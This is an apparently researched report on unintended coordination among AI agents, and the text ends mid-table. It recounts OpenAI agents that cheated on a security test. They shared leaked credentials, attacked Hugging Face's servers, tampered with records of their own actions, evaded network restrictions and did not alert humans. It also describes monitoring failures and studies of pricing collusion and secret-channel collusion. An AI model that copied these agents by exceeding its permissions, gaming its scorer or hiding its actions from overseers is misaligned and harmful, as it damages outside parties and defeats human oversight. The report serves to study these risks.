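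Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for a cat, so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 interpreted the same signal as a dog. In a game between them, each model's written reasoning presented its own code as the usual or natural one.

The researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical copy, and coordination got worse. The share of the time that GPT-5.2 revealed the animal fell from about 75% to about 5%. Otherwise, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light. Copies can coordinate through a signal only if the model uses the same code when sending and receiving.

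Similarity is a disadvantage when agents need to do different things. Geles and colleagues found that drones trained alone chose identical racing lines, and that four copies racing in simulation collided at the first gate 85% of the time. Copies can still divide up work if they observe different things, as the hiders did in hide-and-seek.

### Is this only optimisation?

Emergence isn't an additional cause alongside optimisation. A sceptic could accept all these explanations and still say that "emergence" adds nothing to them. On this view, training raised the reward, as the designers had asked, and they were surprised only because they had not worked out the consequences of their own rules. This is largely right about box surfing, since the simulator's movement rule allowed it from the start and someone who had thought carefully about that rule could have predicted it.

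Some consequences of a game's rules are hard to work out even for people who know the rules completely. The rules of Go are short and public, but the game has about 10¹⁷² possible states, and nobody can calculate perfect play. Wang and colleagues therefore knew that KataGo must have weaknesses, but they had to train an opponent to find them. Finding the best joint policy for a team of agents that each see only part of the situation is also intractable in general. In these cases the surprise does reflect ignorance, but thinking more carefully about the rules would not have removed it.

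Conventions are different because the rules don't determine them. Anyone can work out the two best joint policies in the left-right game, but predicting which one a pair will learn also requires knowing the learning algorithm and the random starting values. With that information, prediction is possible in principle, but for a large network the only practical method may be to repeat the training.

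The phrase "only optimisation" can also mislead because, with several learners, the result may not be the best solution to any problem. In a cycle, each agent improves against its current opponent without getting better overall. The weaker soccer player stops shooting because each shot lowers the team's score, and the team ends up worse than it could have been. Optimisation explains each of these steps, but the outcome also depends on how the agents' learning interacts.

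## What happened when OpenAI's isolated agents began to work together?

In the games described so far, designers put the agents on a team. In July 2026, language-model agents at OpenAI formed their own group during a security test that each was supposed to take alone. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not asked for this coordination or wanted it, and calls it unexpected, although some of its staff had seen agents leaving messages for one another in May and June.

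Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published in August, OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

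### A test for agents working alone

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each, an agent is given a program and has to use a known flaw in it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough computing budget to run for days. Each ran in its own closed-off environment without direct access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

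All the agents installed software from the same internal store, so their environments were not completely separate. An agent could see signs of others using the store and could leave short notes there for them to read. Nothing in the scoring encouraged this, because each agent passed or failed its own task and there was no team reward.

### How the group formed

Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not expose the flag. It had noticed other agents in the store and left a note asking them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the resulting message board. Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours before that note. The agent that left the note did not know about the smaller board, so agents came up with the idea of a shared board independently at least twice that day.

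About ten hours after the first note, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so that it could take over the research. The successor wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate and "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be between about 15% and 49%.

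Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" with a "new boss". METR's figures suggest a looser organisation. This successor sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents could also ignore assignments. Most agents in the test never joined the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them did.

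The simulated soccer players needed billions of training steps to learn to spread out, but these agents divided up work within hours because one could propose a plan in words and others could read and follow it. METR also reports that the agents often understood very terse notes, perhaps because most of the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

### Shared rules

A test, unlike training, does not change the model, so new habits could spread only through what the agents wrote and read. Mailboxes spread this way. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a folder for messages addressed to it, and announced this on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently, because the main board had become overcrowded. This time an agent with the same task began using the mailbox and set up its own. Within about eight hours,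 agents elsewhere were copying them. By 13 July, agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. A file could have an owner, an agent could ask others to hold off on changing something, and an agent planning a risky step would often announce it and wait for vetoes. In one case, a file that several agents depended on disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up what the group had done in a similar case and announced a countdown. When no one vetoed the plan, it restored the file, and the owner thanked it after returning.

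A veto could also restrain the group. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the plan. The restraint was narrow, since both agents were part of a group that was breaking into computer systems at the time.

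On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A later set of agents found the board and adopted the same scheme, so such rules could outlast the agents that invented them.

### Risking a task for the group

Some experiments put an agent's own task at risk. The successor often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One recruit promised to run such an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the information would "save hundreds". The recruit agreed at the end of its reasoning, but METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

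Without a team reward, the agents' own scores gave them no reason to take such risks. However, many recruits thought they had little to lose because they had already seen their flag by a forbidden route and believed this disqualified them. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated before ending its run for an experiment, then reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

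One agent proposed an experiment that several others then carried out, but it withdrew its own version minutes before submitting its answer because the risk to its task seemed too high. Several agents left behind programs that would use the board to tell the others what the scorer did after they submitted their answers. An agent working alone can never observe this, because it shuts down when it submits. The agents that set up these programs noted in their reasoning that only their peers would benefit.

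The early reports showed only that something had read the flag. The successor then revived the project and assigned agents to find more volunteers. On 11 July, a recruit that had received technical help from at least six other agents sent back the start of the command that ran the scorer. This result is the clearest evidence that the group could do something its members could not have done alone.

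### A goal built on a false belief

Within an hour of the first note, one agent had suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without using the flaw, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that a second program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags they already knew how to produce.

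Most of the group's later work therefore addressed a problem that did not exist. The agents' messages helped spread the mistake. The founder described the scorer to its successor as strict, and agents warned newcomers not to look at their flags in case this disqualified them. Agents that submitted an answer shut down without reporting their score, which helps explain why nobody corrected the belief. To get past the imagined check, agents researched ways to tamper with the records of their own actions, and small tests of this succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts.

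The agents also failed in more ordinary ways. The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts". One agent announced a risky step but allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes, received none and went ahead. Another asked for a hold on a shared file, found that someone had changed it anyway, and wrote that the culprit was reckless or malign. Agents set off false alarms while testing their reporting programs and apologised to the board.

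A project to predict when the agents' environments would crash and restart also went badly. Agents announced patterns from a few cases, and others soon disproved them. One volunteer tried to cause a restart and never returned. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

By 13 July, the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. According to METR's report, it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much only distracted them.

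### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next day, another agent found working credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents switched from their own projects to the attack.

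By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Some specialised in particular parts of the work, while others handed out assignments. According to OpenAI, the attack affected 41 production servers, and the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

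The investigators had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
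| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Only 25% mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined because the attack looked useful for their own purposes, so at this point they were acting independently towards the same target more than following orders. The investigators did not check the labels in detail, but a fair number of errors would still leave a large gap between 97% and 25%.

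Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

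The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. The figures for the group's size and the volume of messages are more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents intended, because the figures come largely from the board's own entries.

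OpenAI also chose the period under review, which ended on 13 July and so excluded a later break-in at OpenAI itself. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The investigators stand by their conclusions and credit OpenAI with supplying more data when asked.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

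OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking that began in training. When it reviewed past training runs, it found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. One agent, for example, had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI did not notice at the time. It also found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings when the tools they expected were missing or broken.

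Tasks without a solution made matters worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board mainly when they were stuck.

ExploitGym estimates that an even larger share of the tasks, 30–40%, cannot be solved by using the intended flaw. The figures probably differ because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, however the agent obtained it, so a model could "solve" a task that was impossible by the permitted route.

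A third cause was persistence. OpenAI had trained the internal model to keep working on long problems, and its agents rarely gave up. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to end up on the board. Persistence is useful when a task has a solution, but an agent that keeps working on an impossible task will eventually run out of permitted things to try.

These three causes explain why agents cheated, but not why they worked together. OpenAI believes they learned to do so from an official collaboration tool used in training, which lets a model start a few helper agents, divide a task among them and exchange information. In its view, the models learned that working with other agents helps, and then applied that lesson where they did not have the tool.

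The evidence comes from agents' written reasoning during training. In rare cases, agents without the tool left notes in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to collaborate, and training reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

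This is good evidence that the model learned to use improvised channels during training, but weaker evidence that the habit came from the official tool. Agents could have found a channel by accident, done better on their tasks because of it and received more reward, just as the soccer robots in the opening example learned to pass. That would produce the same rise even if the tool had no effect. The internal model had also trained during the weeks when an earlier message board was in use, so it may have learned about that kind of channel directly.

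OpenAI could separate these explanations by training one version of a model with the tool and another without it, keeping both away from improvised channels during training, and then giving them the same impossible tasks. If only the version trained with the tool started message boards, the tool would be the likely cause. OpenAI reports no such experiment, and METR's review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

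### Warning signs

The agents had been communicating for almost two months before the attack. OpenAI's account includes five main occasions when it could have noticed or did notice something:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent left a note in the software store asking others for a missing file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day. | Its report mentions no response. |
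| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The report describes no action. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected unusual network activity. | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
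| 4 July | Heavy use by agents made the store unavailable. | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They rebuilt the store, and testing resumed on 7 July. |
| 19 July | An alert revealed a further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. | Responders stopped the tests. The next day they found the link to Hugging Face. |

After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a security flaw. The rebuild erased the old messages and blocked the route that agents had used to gain control, but agents were leaving notes in the new store by the afternoon of 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or why it mattered. The responders on 27 June had identified the board, but the information had not reached those leaders.

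The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack ended. Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI now says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI makes the claim already knowing what the monitor needed to detect.

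### A second group on a German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSE wiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits from people in the past decade. Reuters reports that the researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. The posts carry 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), but the agents chose their own names, so the number of agents may differ.

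These agents had to look up facts on the web, usually in five rounds. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then 65 seconds for a later question. OpenAI had apparently meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it. The task made sharing valuable, because an agent with 65 seconds has a lot to gain if another has already posted the answer.

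The agents first managed to post on the wiki on 24 May, and initially they mostly saved useful links. On 16 June, activity jumped and they began to address one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results. A similar shift from saved notes to conversation had occurred in OpenAI's software store. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it created a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The next day, an agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked.

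Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the wiki on 21 June. The agents abruptly stopped posting on 22 June, apart from a few edits in early July. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI found the activity and intervened. OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it, and Nolan notes that the company's statement did not say when it learned of the activity. If the inference is right, some people at OpenAI knew about one improvised message board before their colleagues decided on 27 June that another was no reason to stop a test.

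The researchers think these agents were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI told Reuters that the two cases were unrelated. The agents had a different kind of task and met in a different place. The wiki case therefore suggests that the coordination did not depend on anything specific to ExploitGym. The two cases are not fully independent evidence, since both groups came from the same company and their models may have shared much of their training. The researchers could also see only what the agents posted, not the reasoning behind it.

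More cases followed within weeks. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes other sites where agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had posted messages and shared data to communicate. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites. METR's report also mentions that other companies' agents improvised message boards, so the behaviour is not confined to OpenAI's agents.

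In mid-September, OpenAI itself disclosed six further incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to Gibson's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Later that month, it said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). By 1 October, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). These later figures cover unauthorised activity of all kinds, so they do not show how many cases involved agents working together.

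### Tests and products

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and those that left the first notes in May were in training. The wiki agents also appear to have been in training or testing. None is known to have been serving customers. Public products run with extra instructions, filters and checks that the July agents lacked.

OpenAI built a new test to estimate how often a model working on ExploitGym breaks into infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI reports that this rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround its public products. In preliminary results for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate fell to less than 1% of the original.

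The figure is encouraging, but it measures only break-ins, and OpenAI gives no similar figure for unauthorised communication. It may also be a poor guide to what a large group would do. Few agents were attacking Hugging Face until one showed that it could be done, and then almost every agent on the board joined in. If agents in products could find a shared board, the number taking part might depend less on the average agent's behaviour than on whether a single agent started the attack.

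## What do controlled experiments show about agents that collude or converge without instruction?

The OpenAI incident combined impossible tasks, persistent agents and a shared software store, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In an experiment, researchers can change the rewards, the instructions or the means of communication one at a time. Pricing experiments give the best evidence that agents can coordinate without exchanging messages or being told to coordinate. The evidence that a private channel makes cooperative agents act against their team is much weaker.

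### Why sellers might keep prices high

The two main pricing studies use essentially the same market, in which two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In each period, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1)

units, where x₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) depends on its own price p₁, and x₂ depends in the same way on its rival's price. The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The first firm's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

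If both firms look only at the current period, they charge about $1.47 and earn about $22.30 each. This is the competitive level, where neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. If both charged $1.92, as a single owner of the two firms would, they would earn $33.75 each. But either firm could then cut its price to about $1.66 and earn about $41.20, while its rival's profit would fall to about $20.

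The threat of punishment can remove this temptation. Suppose both firms charge $1.47 for one period after any price cut and then return to $1.92. The firm that cut its price gains about $7.40 in the period of the cut and loses about $11.50 in the next. Cutting doesn't pay if the firm values next period's profit at least 65% as much as this period's.

Economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments of this kind. Such collusion does not necessarily defeat the designer's purpose, since a pricing program that colludes may be doing exactly what its owner wants, at the expense of customers.

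### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set the prices. Each program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s, where the situation consists of recent prices. After each period, the program updates one entry:

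new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest estimate for any price a′ in that situation. The learning rate α sets how quickly the estimates change, and δ is the weight on future profit. A program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.

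The programs started with no information about the market, could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. They typically settled on prices somewhat below what a single owner would charge, but well above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. Collusion was weaker with three or four firms but still substantial, and it also appeared when the firms had different costs or demand varied at random.

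High prices alone would have been poor evidence of collusion. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning programs chose how much to produce and kept prices up by producing less. Programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits cut output even more. These programs could not punish a rival, so they had probably failed to learn the most profitable strategy rather than learned to collude. A firm would soon replace a program that made this mistake, but would have no reason to replace one that colluded successfully.

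The most obvious objection is that the programs learned too slowly, needing hundreds of thousands of periods to finish. For a shop that changes its prices once an hour, 300,000 periods would take 34 years. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue. They reply that they deliberately chose a slow method to show what programs eventually learn, and that prices began to rise much earlier. Critics also point out that competitors could easily exploit such programs.

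Another objection is that the result depends on the programs' settings. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that outcomes can change substantially if the programs know that lower prices sell more. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that Asker's programs also differed from earlier ones in whether they explored randomly or mechanically. They maintain that with random exploration, even programs that learn only from the prices they charge develop genuinely collusive strategies. This reply defends the original finding but also confirms that it depends on a design choice, and firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

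### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained when they are deployed, so the objection about slow learning doesn't apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put a separate GPT-4 agent in charge of each firm for 300 periods. Every period, each agent received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest colluding or retaliating, and the agent was not told that its rival was a program. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

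The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. The cautious version told agents not to take actions that would undermine profitability. The exploratory version encouraged them to try risky options and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. With the exploratory version, the average price over the last 50 periods was $1.69 and the average profit was $28.60, a little more than halfway between the competitive profit and what a single owner would earn. The cautious version led to higher prices and near-maximum profits. Some agents charged more than a single owner would, which is more than collusion requires and reduces profits.

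In February 2026, the researchers repeated the cautious version with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.20, so the effect persisted but was smaller than with GPT-4.

The agents could price well. When GPT-4 ran the only firm in a market, it captured 99% of the best possible profit in almost all of the later periods. To find out what kept prices high with two firms, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 4 cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting the rival lowered it by about the same amount. These shifts are good evidence that the written plans influenced prices, although erasing the agent's other notes may also have contributed. Plans to avoid price wars probably explain only part of the high prices, since even the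 exploratory agents charged 22 cents more than the competitive price.

The evidence of actual punishment is weaker than for the simple programs. With the cautious instructions, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next period, and this response roughly halved in each period after that. At this rate, a firm that cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 for one period would gain about $7.40 and later lose only about $2.60, so the average response is too small to make undercutting unprofitable. Agents may respond more strongly to large cuts than this average suggests. If they don't, their caution probably keeps prices high more than retaliation does.

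Fish and colleagues use a broader definition of algorithmic collusion, which requires only that learning algorithms price above the competitive level without human design. Their results clearly meet this definition, but it is less certain whether they meet the stricter one, which requires punishment to sustain the prices.

The researchers also tried to weaken collusion by telling agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory, the threat of punishment should deter an impatient firm less. The average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. But the instruction didn't specify how much less later profit was worth, so an agent could follow it and still find price cuts unattractive.

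When a cautious agent was paired with an exploratory one, both charged more than the competitive price. The exploratory agent charged less than its rival and earned more. Collusive pricing therefore did not depend on both agents having identical instructions.

A business owner could have trouble noticing any of this. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines already use generative AI for pricing, but the experiment used a much simpler market and does not show that the airlines' prices are collusive.

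Firms can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models decided how much to produce of several goods. Suppose two goods cost nothing to make, and each sells at a price of 12 minus the total quantity of that good produced. If two firms compete in both goods, each makes 4 units of each good, the price is 4, and each firm earns 32. If each firm makes 6 units of one good and leaves the other to its rival, the price rises to 6 and each earns 36. *Institutional AI* (2026), which bases its own experiment on this one, reports that firms with a lasting memory came to specialise in this way without communicating directly.

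### Giving agents a secret channel

The pricing agents could not send messages, but Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), agents played a bluffing game and a game about managing a shared resource. The researchers offered them secret tools for colluding and described the tools as unfair and harmful to others. Agents still used them when this gave them an advantage. Nobody told the agents to collude, but the researchers had offered them tools for it, so they did not have to think of the idea themselves.

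Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, gave agents a less suggestive opportunity to collude. The agents shared a goal in one of three tasks: allocating software jobs, scheduling meetings, or managing hospital patients and supplies. In the software task, each agent can claim one job. The team scores more for completing more jobs, especially urgent ones, and less when agents choose jobs that don't suit their skills or when two claim the same job. The agents discuss their plans over several rounds before choosing.

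The researchers measure harm to the common goal as regret, F(x*) − F(x), where F is the team's score, x is what the agents chose and x* is the best combination of choices. They call a subgroup collusive if its choices lower the team's score by at least a set amount, Δ. On its own, this definition would also count honest mistakes, so they compare the same tasks with and without a secret channel.

They also measure whether the subgroup benefits at the others' expense. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. "Coalition advantage" is the average regret of agents outside the subgroup minus the average regret of those inside it. For example, if outsiders could each have earned 4 more points and insiders 1 more, the advantage is 3. A language model also reads the messages and rates the signs of collusion from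 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without hinting that they should use it against the others. They call the result "unprompted collusion" if the pair then appears to pursue a goal of its own. In another condition, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward:

| Change after adding the private channel | No instruction to favour the pair | Instruction to favour the pair |
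|---|---|---|
| Models with any increase in coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first column are weak evidence of collusion. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to go up or down, it would go up in 11 or more of the 19 models about one time in three. The researchers' statistical test found no reliable increase in advantage across the 19 models.

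The collusion rating rose reliably, by 0.51 points on average, but a rating of 1 means "very weak hints of collusion", and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In a message the paper presents as an example, an agent tells its partner which job it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which would be sensible in any channel. The extra channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. Giving the same two agents an extra channel that everyone could read would help to separate the two effects.

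Claude Sonnet 4.5 received higher collusion ratings with the private channel, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating did not change. Claude Opus 4.6 showed little coalition advantage in any of the three tasks, even when instructed to favour the pair. Larger models generally showed less unprompted collusion in their actions than smaller ones.

GPT-4.1-mini is the best candidate for unprompted collusion in actions as well as words. After it stood out in the first ten trials, the researchers increased the number of trials to 50 and found a statistically significant rise in coalition advantage. They call this result exploratory because they chose the model for its high score. If the 50 trials include the first ten, the estimate is probably too high. New trials alone would give a fairer estimate.

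Agents also often planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Copies of Kimi K2 told to favour their pair did this in the software task. To check whether other agents had taken the best jobs first, the researchers let the colluders choose first. This made no significant difference, so the colluders had missed better options available to them. Intending to collude was not enough, because the agents also had to work out which choices would benefit them.

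An agent's position mattered too. In the hospital task, some groups had instructions to sabotage the common goal even at their own expense. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies sabotaged it more reliably than groups of ordinary departments, which had fewer ways to affect the outcome.

### A thousand agents, two meaningless options

Agents can also end up doing the same thing without a shared goal. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported on an experiment that had just appeared in *Science Advances*. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) is an earlier version of the study.

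Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions, chosen at random. One agent at a time sees a list of all the others' current opinions and chooses again. It has no memory of earlier rounds, gets no reward for agreeing and is not told to follow the majority. After each agent has had about ten turns on average, the researchers check whether the whole group agrees.

In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 simulations, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. A group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents did not reach agreement. When the researchers repeatedly split this group by opinion, the smaller groups eventually became stable.

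For almost every model, one formula describes the probability that an agent picks the first option:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

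Suppose 60% of a large group holds the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent picks that opinion with probability 77%, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55% and the majority tends to shrink, with the dividing line between growing and shrinking at β = 1.

Full agreement requires a stronger pull, because a few agents may still dissent at random. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent has about an e^(−2β) chance of picking the other option. The expected number of dissenters in a group of N agents is about N × e^(−2β), which falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2. For 1,000 agents, β must exceed about 3.5.

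For most models, the majority force β also falls in larger groups, so there is a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tested. The evidence at that size is thin, because the comparison of how long groups took to agree includes only one run with 1,000 agents, using GPT-4 Turbo, and the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from its measured β. More capable models generally had higher limits, but all the models tested are now more than two years old.

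This kind of convergence requires much less than joint planning. An agent only has to read a list and lean towards the more common answer. It doesn't need to know why the others chose as they did or keep a promise, and because the agents all end up doing the same thing, they don't have to divide up work. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

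He also warned that agents which are individually well-behaved could settle into a harmful state through conformity alone. The mechanism makes this possible, but the experiment didn't test it, because neither option was better than the other. Agents might follow the majority less readily if they had good reason to think it was wrong.

### Comparing the conditions

| Experiment | Reward or stated goal | Channel | Instruction | Outcome |
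|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Own profit | Prices only | None; learning by trial and error | High prices and punishment of price cuts |
| Fish and colleagues | Own profit | Prices only | Maximise long-run profit | High prices, but weaker evidence of punishment |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Success in a game | Secret tools for colluding | None to collude; tools described as unfair | Agents used the tools when they gave an advantage |
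| Nakamura and colleagues, unprompted condition | Team's score | Public channel, plus a private one for two agents | Cooperate with the team | Higher collusion ratings, but no reliable change in actions |
| De Marzo and colleagues | None | List of the others' choices | Choose an option | Agreement, up to a size that depends on the model |

High prices helped the pricing agents meet their goal, which they could pursue without sending messages. The agents in the software and hospital tasks could talk privately, but their actions changed little unless the researchers instructed them to put themselves first. A motive to coordinate therefore seems to matter more than the ability to talk privately, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

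In all these experiments, the researchers also supplied whatever the agents used to coordinate, whether prices, tools, a channel or a list. The results therefore don't show how often agents would build a channel of their own, as OpenAI's agents did.

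## How much of this coordination can be forecast?

Forecasts of unintended coordination have to rely mainly on evidence from self-play and the incidents of 2026. Self-play gave good reason to expect agents to help one another when helping is rewarded, but almost no basis for predicting a message board made of folder names or an attack on an outside company.

### What carries over from self-play

| | Self-play in games | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
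|---|---|---|
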